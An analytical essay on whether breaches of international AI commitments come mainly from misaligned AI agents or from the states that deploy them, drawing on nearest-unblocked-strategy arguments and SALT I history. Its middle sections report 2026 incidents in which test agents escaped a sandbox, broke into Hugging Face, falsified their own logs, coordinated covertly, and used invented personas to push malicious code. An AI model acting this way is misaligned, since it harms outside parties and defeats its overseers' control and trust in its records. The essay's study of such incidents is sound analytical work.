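# Whether evasion of AI commitments comes from the AI itself or from its state

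## What an AI commitment is, and two ways it can be evaded

An AI commitment is a promise that one state makes to another about its artificial intelligence. Some proposed commitments cover how a state builds AI, such as how much computing power it may use to train a single system. In a behavioural commitment, a state promises that its finished AI systems will not take specified kinds of action, whatever goals they may have. Behavioural commitments matter more as governments begin to use AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and then act on their own over many steps.

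A rival can keep to the wording of such a promise and still gain the advantage the promise was meant to rule out. This can happen in two ways. The rival's AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not intend, and it may find a way to achieve them that the rule does not block. Or the AI may be obedient, and its government may tell it to seek the same advantage through means the rule permits. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article proposing agents that would refuse orders in breach of a named treaty, includes both cases when it lists the risk that agents exploit loopholes "whether by state order or not" among the obstacles to AI agreements. What a treaty should contain and what its inspectors should examine depend partly on which danger is bigger.

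### Why states might promise behaviour

Proof that a rival's AI has no dangerous aims would be a more direct assurance, but nobody can supply it yet. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system produces the right outputs. Engineers don't write its goals in by hand and can't reliably identify them after training.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron signatures with a detector, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no counterpart for AI. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer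 a network into parts a person can understand, does not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

Proposals for AI agreements therefore tend to be limited to things an outsider might be able to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three: where the computers are, whether known computers are running a large training job, and whether reported test results are authentic. It acknowledges that these are substitutes for an ideal agreement, which might rest on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. The field understands AI safety too poorly for that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise focuses on checking compliance with rules on models, data and code.

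A behavioural commitment also avoids the question of an AI's goals and is closer to the events that states fear. If one state's agent breaks into another's power grid, the victim can complain even if no one can say what the agent wanted. A behavioural commitment would probably also expose fewer secrets. Proving an AI's goals, if it ever became possible, would probably mean opening the model to a rival's experts, and *Treaty-Following AI* notes that fear of exposing secrets has caused arms control agreements to fail before. This advantage is only relative, because checking how a state uses its agents can be intrusive too.

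### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The best-known real example is a single sentence from the meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that it wrote "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The sentence rules out one act, an AI system deciding to use nuclear weapons, whatever the system's goals are.

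The commitment is thin. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called it a basic principle to build from. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the understanding forward. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, "I wouldn't call it an agreement", but he still considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting.

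The US-China sentence covers only the decision on nuclear use, leaving open the actions that inform and execute it. In 2022, by contrast, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects the wordings that nuclear-armed states have used.

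AI is already entering nuclear command on the informing side. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that parts of nuclear command systems now use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American position in the White House, told ChinaTalk that people who take that position to mean no AI in nuclear command are profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout those systems, with the initial decision to use a weapon kept for the president. Vaddi described AI that recommends options to a president during a war, for example by flagging targets that other strikes have already destroyed. On the executing side, he raised the possibility that, some decades from now, a president could approve one broad option and autonomous systems already in the region could then strike the targets without asking again.

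*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes how this could go wrong with a human still in charge. An AI system generates false threat data, the backup systems fail to correct it, the operators do not check the source, and someone draws up a strike recommendation based on it. A person then makes the decision. Every step is consistent with the 2024 sentence. That person may not be much of a safeguard, because people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a weakness that the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* discusses as automation bias. The advice may also be skewed towards nuclear use. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

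A newer understanding is broader but no more exact. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is even looser, with Xi calling on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

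### Violation and evasion

A violation is doing what the commitment forbids. If an AI system decided on its own to fire a nuclear weapon, that would violate the 2024 statement. Evasion is using means the text does not forbid to gain what the commitment was meant to deny. For example, a government that wanted nuclear decisions at machine speed could leave a human at the end of the chain with one recommended option on the screen and thirty seconds to approve it. A human would still control the decision in the literal sense.

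The line between violating a commitment and using a gap in it is not perfectly sharp. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's terms to be read in the light of its object and purpose, so a tribunal might find a violation where a government thought it had found a gap. But there are limits to how broadly a tribunal can read a treaty, and a political declaration like the one from Lima is unlikely to come before a tribunal.

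*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might agree to restrain their agents from infiltrating each other's key data networks or attacking critical infrastructure. In a hypothetical agreement of this kind, states X and Y each promise not to let their AI agents intrude on the other's infrastructure networks, the computer systems that run electricity, water and telecommunications.

X wants leverage over Y in case of a crisis. It could get this by planting hidden access in Y's power grid, but the promise forbids that. The promise does not mention the company that makes the grid's control equipment, so X's agents could buy up that company's debt or negotiate contracts that give X a say over spare parts. They could also study the grid from published maps, tenders and outage records. These are permitted channels, meaning courses of action that the text leaves open.

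### What a ban costs the actor

The choice X faces has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the set of actions open to an actor, B the set of actions that the commitment bans, and U the actor's objective, a function that gives each action a number for how much the actor gains from it. An actor that respects the ban picks the best action in A that is not in B:

choice = arg max U(a), for a in A but not in B

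The cost of the ban to the actor is the difference between the best action overall and the best action still allowed:

cost = max U(a) over all of A − max U(a) over A without B

Say that intrusion is worth 10 to X, leverage over the supplier 9, and public data 4. Without a promise, X intrudes and gets 10. If X promises not to intrude, it turns to the supplier and gets 9, so the promise rules out the worst of the three acts but reduces X's gain by only a tenth. If Y notices and the two states extend the ban to suppliers, X falls back on public data and gets 4, which is 6 less than it would get with no ban. So Y can judge a rule's strength better by the value of the best option it leaves open than by the value of the option it closes.

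We can use the same numbers to work out whether X would cheat outright. Suppose X could intrude in secret, with an expected penalty p equal to the chance of getting caught times the damage if it is. Intrusion is then worth 10 − p. While the supplier route is open, X prefers it to intrusion if p is above 1. Once the treaty closes that route, p has to exceed 6 to deter X from intruding. Closing loopholes without improving detection can therefore lead a party that would have evaded a treaty to violate it instead.

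Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, know this pattern well. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says that when designers penalise the behaviour their system ranks best, the system may next choose the most similar behaviour that does not trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds a reason to expect the substitute to be nearly as bad, namely that the penalised behaviour probably scored highly by the system's own measure.

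The pattern appears only when an actor chooses actions for their consequences and the setting is too rich for the people writing the rule to list every close substitute. *Nearest unblocked strategy* contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where anyone can check that no other square does the same job as a forbidden centre square. Relations between two industrial states involve too many possible actions for such a check. Capability also matters, because a cleverer agent may discover more permitted actions, and each one either narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. A new channel worth 9.5 to X would halve X's loss from the original ban.

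The formula applies no matter whose objective U is. Suppose first that U belongs to X's government, which wants a hold over Y, and that the agent just carries out orders. The government compares the options worth 10, 9 and 4. It has promised not to take the first, so it sends the agent to the supplier, the option worth 9. Now suppose that the government wants only to keep its promise. It has deployed an agent to forecast Y's electricity demand, and training has left the agent with a drive for accurate forecasts that outweighs almost everything else. Access to the grid's own systems would be worth 10 to the agent, the supplier's maintenance records 9, and public data 4. With intrusion blocked, this agent also goes after the supplier, so the two cases look much alike to Y.

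*Nearest unblocked strategy* makes the comparison with people, but cautiously, because humans obeying the law are a poor model for an algorithm. When a law bans a profitable practice and businesses expect no penalty for following only its letter, they very often adopt a similar practice that falls just outside the law's wording.

### Four cases, and two more actors

The possible cases differ in whether the AI system follows its state and whether the state intends to honour the purpose of its promise as well as the letter.

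| | X means to keep its word | X does not mean to keep its word |
|---|---|---|
| **The system follows X** | Compliance, accidents aside | State-directed evasion: X orders its agents to work on the supplier |
| **The system does not follow X** | AI-originated evasion: the agents work on the supplier, and X neither ordered nor wanted it | X, the system or both may be the source |

The bottom right-hand case is messy because X might order modest pressure on the supplier while the agents, for reasons of their own, go much further. X's ministers might then not know which of the results they had asked for. The top row is also complicated, because an agent loyal to X's interests can bend rules for X's benefit without being ordered to.

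The table also assumes that only X and its system are involved, but a private company will often have built the system. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while AI is driven by private companies, which weigh their own risks and rewards and may undervalue the national interest. A developer in X could train agents to serve the company first, or could use its own agents against Y's supplier for commercial reasons, without any instruction from the government that made the promise. *Treaty-Following AI* calls the question of private actors' agents critical but covers only agents that states deploy.

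An outsider can also take over a state's agent. *Treaty-Following AI* lists methods such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, forged credentials, and swapped configuration files. A third state or a criminal group that captured one of X's agents this way could send it into Y's power grid. One of X's own agents would then have done what the promise forbids, although neither X nor the agent had chosen it.

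## The case that the AI itself is the main threat

A government can sign a behavioural commitment in good faith, order its AI agents to respect it and still fail to keep it, because it can instruct those agents but can't fully control them. Y may therefore gain little from knowing that X is honest. The case for treating the AI itself as the main threat rests on an argument that predates modern AI agents and on two incidents from July 2026.

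### Why each patch invites a new route

*Nearest unblocked strategy* presents a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, used to make the argument. Designers build an AI to make people happy, and at first it does so in ways they like. Then it gains new options, and the one that scores best is giving people heroin. The designers add a penalty for that. The AI behaves acceptably until its options expand again, when it settles on another chemical or trick that has nearly the same effect. The designers add another penalty, and the cycle repeats.

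The cycle continues because neither the penalties nor a behavioural commitment changes the AI's goal. Each patch appears to work until the AI gains new abilities or access that open another bad route. Three years without a detected violation would therefore give treaty monitors only weak evidence about the fourth if X upgraded its agents in between.

A chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden moves, because people can define a win exactly even though they can't list all the winning moves. Nobody can define "leverage over Y's power grid" that exactly, because X and Y trade with each other and any large supplier has some leverage. The people drafting the treaty therefore have to name particular routes to such leverage.

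An agent doesn't need to be very intelligent to get around a restriction. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps blundering by moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well move the queen to the left-hand edge instead, because the fault that caused the first blunder is still there.

Skill at searching does make the problem worse, because the agent needs only one gap, while the drafters have to cover every close substitute for a banned act. As a rough calculation, suppose they have a 95% chance of covering each substitute, and that these chances are independent. They then have a 60% chance of covering all of them if there are ten, but only an 8% chance if a more capable agent can find fifty. Real gaps aren't independent, and one well-chosen general clause might close dozens of them, but then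 the parties have to agree on what the clause means.

Treaties are also slow to amend. An engineer who spots a bad route can add a penalty the same afternoon, but X and Y would have to agree that the route was a problem and then negotiate the wording, while the agents kept working.

### Whether training can teach a rule's purpose

The argument no longer holds if training can give an AI regard for a rule's purpose, because the AI then stops looking for the nearest substitute for what the rule forbids. Most people who are told not to read a colleague's letters don't start opening the colleague's parcels, because they know what the rule is for. *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers a version of this objection, that an agent ought to be able to generalise from a few examples of what people don't want.

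Its reply is that such concepts look simple only to people who already have them. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that don't poison people is very complicated to define, and "low-value" is even more complicated. Human-labelled examples are unlikely to cover all of this complexity, so an agent that learned from them could behave well in familiar cases and go wrong in new ones. A short instruction like "do this, but not in a bad way" would be safe only with an agent that had absorbed everything people care about.

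This reply is weaker for treaties than for AI in general. X's agents need only recognise that a plan might give X some control over Y's grid, and ask a human before going ahead, which doesn't require them to share all human values. The entry itself accepts that people might survive the cycle of patches if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing from them and let them change its goals, but advises against relying on this.

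The reply also assumes that the hard part is teaching the AI the concept. The agents in the 2026 incidents could often state what was outside their task, so the more pressing doubt is whether that knowledge affects what they do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site at OpenAI and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

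In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The instructions allowed only that method and included a warning that any other would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

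Many of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave notes for one another in an internal software store, and turned it into a message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. They also count about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

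OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online. The outside investigators found that the agents instead hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

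The agents attacked a company to get round an inspection that didn't exist. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

The finding on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was judged the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part in the attack, classified the motives. The investigators had no time to check its work closely and could not rule out that it had misled them.

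In the Hugging Face incident, the agents mostly pursued their assigned task by a forbidden route rather than an alien goal. The one exception was that OpenAI wanted them to exploit a flaw, and they pursued a passing mark instead, a common fault known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

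Some of the behaviour fits that description less well. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. The analysis found an unassigned goal of helping peers or the group in 21 of the 100 agents. OpenAI thinks this habit was an unintended result of training in which agents did better by collaborating through an official tool.

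The distinction matters less for a treaty than it might seem to. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the AI have a goal that the ban leaves intact, and the goal of getting a passing mark was enough. X's AI agents could break X's promise while trying to do the job X had given them.

The incident also shows how quickly agents can find a new route after a patch. In late June, agents in an earlier run had taken control of the same software store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, blocked the known weak points by 6 July, and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI owned the machines and wrote the rules, and could change either without a rival's consent.

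OpenAI was sincere, in that it didn't know what its agents had done, though its staff had seen warning signs. On 27 June they traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its own data. It didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. A government in that position could issue a false denial while believing it was true.

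### Knowing the limit and crossing it

Wijk and colleagues checked the agents' written reasoning in between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether the agents considered their work cheating. Agents often noted that they or others were doing something unintended, and the researchers found no agent that had concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. These findings are evidence against a July article in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

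A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, and asked the board for consent. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the second agent dropped it. These cases, though rare, show that regard for a rule's purpose can change what an agent does. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in.

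This makes the reply about labelled examples seem slightly misdirected, because these agents had a workable concept of "out of bounds" and mostly overrode it, often because the task looked impossible and other agents were already taking part. Their behaviour also counts against the simple fix that *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends, which is to keep an AI within a set of approved methods instead of banning bad ones one at a time. The ExploitGym instructions approved a single method, but only in words, and the agents were able to do much more.

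OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, which the website's controls did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI adds that it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Training may be able to teach an AI to respect a rule's purpose, but training on hard tasks with imperfect marking can also weaken that respect.

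The best evidence on the hopeful side also comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. When it ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. These figures are preliminary, cover one kind of test, and come from a company with an interest in the result. A hundredfold cut would also not be enough on its own. By a rough calculation, it would reduce the 700 agents in the attack to seven, and in July a single agent found the login details that the others then used.

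Investigators may also be unable to tell from the records what an agent did. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the researchers found were small trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtler cases.

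### The AISI runs

A similar incident happened later in July at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

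Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Agents acted outside their remit in about a fifth of the 43 runs that included Mythos 5 and in one of the 35 that included Sol. The total of 19 overstates the number of separate incidents, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

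Here too, the agent was pursuing its assigned goal. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete the challenge and that deception emerged as a by-product, without any instruction to deceive. Faulty prompts had led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but this can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also can't yet establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An agent that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise would be less alarming than one that knew the maintainer was real, though the maintainer would have been just as exposed.

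One of the two incidents was a violation and the other was evasion. OpenAI's agents broke an instruction that ruled out what they did. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering or to leave outsiders on the internet alone. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models broke no rules and found loopholes, which he calls "genie behavior". However, GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

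AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It left a gap in its rules and relied on the models to fill it from the evident purpose of the exercise. The models went out of bounds in 10 runs, a small minority of the total. A treaty between states would have similar gaps, and the states would rely on their agents in the same way.

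AISI's case is also the closer of the two to that of a sincere state, because AISI is part of one. AISI had no hostile purpose and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it on 28 July, but the activity had already been going on for three days. If Britain had promised other countries that its agents wouldn't target their citizens, and the maintainer had lived in one of those countries, Britain would have had to explain a breach that no official had ordered.

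### From a test to a treaty

No treaty covered any of these agents. The incidents show that agents can cross an operator's limits without being told to, but not how often agents would undermine a promise between states. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The missing safeguards are a reason to discount both incidents, but perhaps a weaker one for states than for ordinary users. A cyber agency would probably want the filters off too, since they are meant to block the kind of work it does. It might also prefer a model that doesn't give up on hard problems, and OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. But a state could keep its agents on closed networks and monitor them as they run. OpenAI says the monitoring it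 has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A commitment can itself make agents more likely to misbehave. Both sets of investigators point to hard or impossible tasks as a cause of misbehavior, and a ban can make a task impossible. Suppose X's forecasting agent has to predict Y's electricity demand to within 1%, and can do so only with data from inside Y's grid. If X forbids intrusion, as it promised, but keeps the 1% target, the agent has no permitted way to meet it. X can reduce the risk by relaxing the target or by training its agents to report failure honestly. To do either in time, its officials would have to know which of their agents' tasks the treaty had made impossible.

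## The case that the state is the main threat

Suppose engineers fixed everything that went wrong in July 2026, and X's agents did exactly what X's government told them. Y would no longer have to worry about an agent breaking into its power grid to get a better forecast. It would still have to worry about X, because if X's government wanted leverage over Y, it could order its agents to target the company that supplies Y's grid.

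Better alignment can make this worse. In the earlier example, leverage over the supplier was worth 9 to X and public data was worth 4. If X's agents stuck to a long and delicate plan only 40% of the time, and a failed plan gained X nothing, the supplier route would be worth 3.6 on average, so X would do better to have its staff collect public data. If the agents stuck to the plan 95% of the time, the supplier route would be worth 8.55, and X would choose it. Reliability depends on skill as well as obedience, but to the extent that alignment research makes agents more obedient, it makes evasion more attractive to a government that already wants it.

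### Two firms and a secret dividend

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, whose proposal for law-following AI is the model for the agents in *Treaty-Following AI*, has made a more general argument. States and companies can act only through agents, which until recently meant people, so their promises are worth little unless they can show that their agents will keep them. An agent that follows only the intent of its principal, the person or body whose instructions it is supposed to carry out, can't provide that assurance, because the principal may want the benefits of a deal without its obligations.

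O'Keefe illustrates this with two firms that lead the development of advanced AI. They consider a deal to adopt minimum safety measures instead of racing, and to split the profits. The first firm worries that the second will build an agent to maximise the value of the second firm's shares. Such an agent could create another agent that quietly earns money and sends cheques directly to the second firm's shareholders. The money might never pass through the second firm, so the first would struggle to claim its half even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts that would hear the claim. Because of these worries, the firms probably don't sign.

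No agent in this example is misaligned. The second firm wanted its owners to be richer, and its agent achieved that. The firm didn't have to think of the cheques itself, because a broad instruction was enough. The cheques look like evasion because a promise to share the firm's profits doesn't clearly cover money that never becomes the firm's profit. Corrupting a court, by contrast, is plainly against the law.

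O'Keefe proposes that both firms use only agents that obey the law, instruct them to treat the deal as binding, and let a neutral third party inspect them in confidence. He also addresses evasion directly by requiring both firms to accept the reading that restricts their agents more wherever the deal is ambiguous. He expects some gaps to remain. There would probably be more between states, because a firm can sue, whereas Y usually has no court that can compel X.

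### A state with billions to spend

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats the state as the adversary. In its threat model, verification has to withstand a government with the most advanced capabilities, physical access to its own AI chips, and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating it. A state has a motive to push ahead secretly because it keeps most of the benefits of more capable AI for itself, while the rest of the world shares the risk of a catastrophe.

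Companies train their biggest models in a few large data centres, partly because that is cheaper. A state hiding a banned training run could instead spread it over many smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and accept the inefficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore warns against assuming that states are limited to the methods companies now use to save money. It recommends measures that make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long.

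These are assumptions for testing a design, not findings about how governments behave. They also concern secret violations more than evasion. Even a ruthless government has little reason to spend billions on deceiving inspectors while a good permitted channel is open to it, as the supplier route is to X.

### SALT I and the warheads it didn't count

Governments were using permitted channels long before AI. In May 1972, after the negotiations called SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement limiting their long-range nuclear missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles to around 1,500 during the SALT I years.

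The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles after 1 July 1972. A protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. No article limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles.

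This left room for MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send them to different targets. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each and have 3,000 warheads without adding a launcher. The warheads would be smaller, but Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later remarked that one kiloton and fifty kilotons both mean death and destruction.

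Both sides used the gap in the agreement. When Brezhnev met Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, in March 1974, neither accused the other of breaking it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Brezhnev pointed out that the United States already had multiple warheads when it signed, and that the Soviet Union, which had been behind, had since developed them. He added that neither side could monitor these warheads by national means, such as satellites.

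Brezhnev offered to close the gap by allowing each side 1,000 missiles with multiple warheads. Kissinger didn't rule this out, but he objected that the United States might already have finished 80% of its programme, while the Soviet Union hadn't started. To Americans, the deal would look like stopping for five years while the Soviets caught up. An activity that an agreement permits is harder to restrict once one party has gone further with it than the other.

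The two men also disagreed about what counted as a new missile. Kissinger believed the Soviet Union was developing four, but conceded that this was "just a question of definition". Brezhnev insisted that it was only improving old ones, and drew a silo to show how a designer could put a different missile in it. He added that the Americans had put Minuteman III in the same hole as its predecessor, "though it is a new rocket".

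The agreement's expiry date left another way around it. At the May 1972 summit in Moscow, Brezhnev complained to President Richard Nixon about an American plan for ten large new submarines. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger replied that the first would enter service in 1979, after the agreement expired. While in force, the agreement restricted what the United States could deploy but not what it could design. Nixon argued that a permanent agreement would deal with the problem.

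### The SS-19

The best-known dispute was about missile size. Article II banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides had not agreed on how large a missile had to be to count as heavy.

Nixon raised the problem at the summit. He wanted both sides to be free to modernise within silos of the same size, and to add an American statement that modernisation would not make the missiles significantly bigger, meaning by more than 15%. Otherwise, he said, a critic in the Senate could claim that the Soviet Union was free to double the size of its missiles. Brezhnev disliked the idea of a one-sided statement, which would look like "one kind of an agreement in Moscow and another in Washington". He preferred a joint rule and summed up the discussion as no significant increase in the size of silos and missiles, but he still had to consult his colleagues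 on what "significant" meant.

The resulting joint rule covered only silos. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* from later talks, Kissinger asks Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko whether he will accept 10–15%, and Gromyko replies, "In general, we are." The delegations recorded that figure as a common understanding on silo dimensions.

On missiles, the United States made the kind of statement that Brezhnev had objected to. On 26 May, the day of the signing, its delegation said it regretted that the Soviets would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. It announced that the United States would consider any missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service on either side.

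The silo rule was also looser than it sounds. If a silo grew by 15% in both width and depth, its volume would grow by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Designers could also fit a bigger missile in an unchanged silo by using more of the space, and in 1974 Kissinger complimented Brezhnev on how skilfully Soviet designers had done this.

The Soviet Union then began deploying the SS-19, a successor to its light missiles that was so large that the United States raised the matter in early 1975. A State Department report, printed with a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, concludes that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. According to the report, the Soviet delegation had maintained throughout the negotiations that an agreed definition was not essential and had made clear that it did not accept the American one.

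So the two governments had different promises in mind. The Americans expected the Soviets not to replace light missiles with much larger ones, but they had only their own statement to support this. The Soviets had promised not to put heavy missiles in light silos and not to enlarge the silos by more than 10–15%, but they had never agreed that a missile the size of the SS-19 was heavy. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the commission that handled such disputes, warned the senators not to treat silence as agreement, and in this case the Soviets had voiced their disagreement.

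Some critics thought the gap was deliberate. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the ambiguities in SALT I served Soviet strategic interests and were not accidents of negotiation or Soviet misunderstandings. The Soviet refusal to define "heavy" is consistent with that. However, the United States could be suspected of the same thing, because it signed an agreement that ignored multiple warheads when it led in them. The two sides eventually agreed on a boundary between light and heavy missiles, based on a missile's weight at launch and the weight it could deliver, in the SALT II treaty, which they signed in June 1979, seven years after the first agreement.

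Missiles have no goals, so misalignment played no part in this. Governments and their designers found all of these channels without help from AI.

### A chip built to fit under a limit

The AI industry has a similar case, although a company was responsible. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain thresholds, including one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon began selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it under the limit. Nvidia made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800.

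The United States changed its thresholds in October 2023 to cover both chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the newer criteria depend on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres.

Nvidia designed the A800 to make sales, and neither government had told it to. The limit was a regulation the United States had imposed by itself rather than an agreement between states. The case is still a warning for treaty drafters, because engineers who know the exact limit can design around it. A government that wanted to evade a similar treaty limit could ask its own chip companies to do what Nvidia did.

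### State-linked operators already direct AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but doesn't give its evidence for this. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

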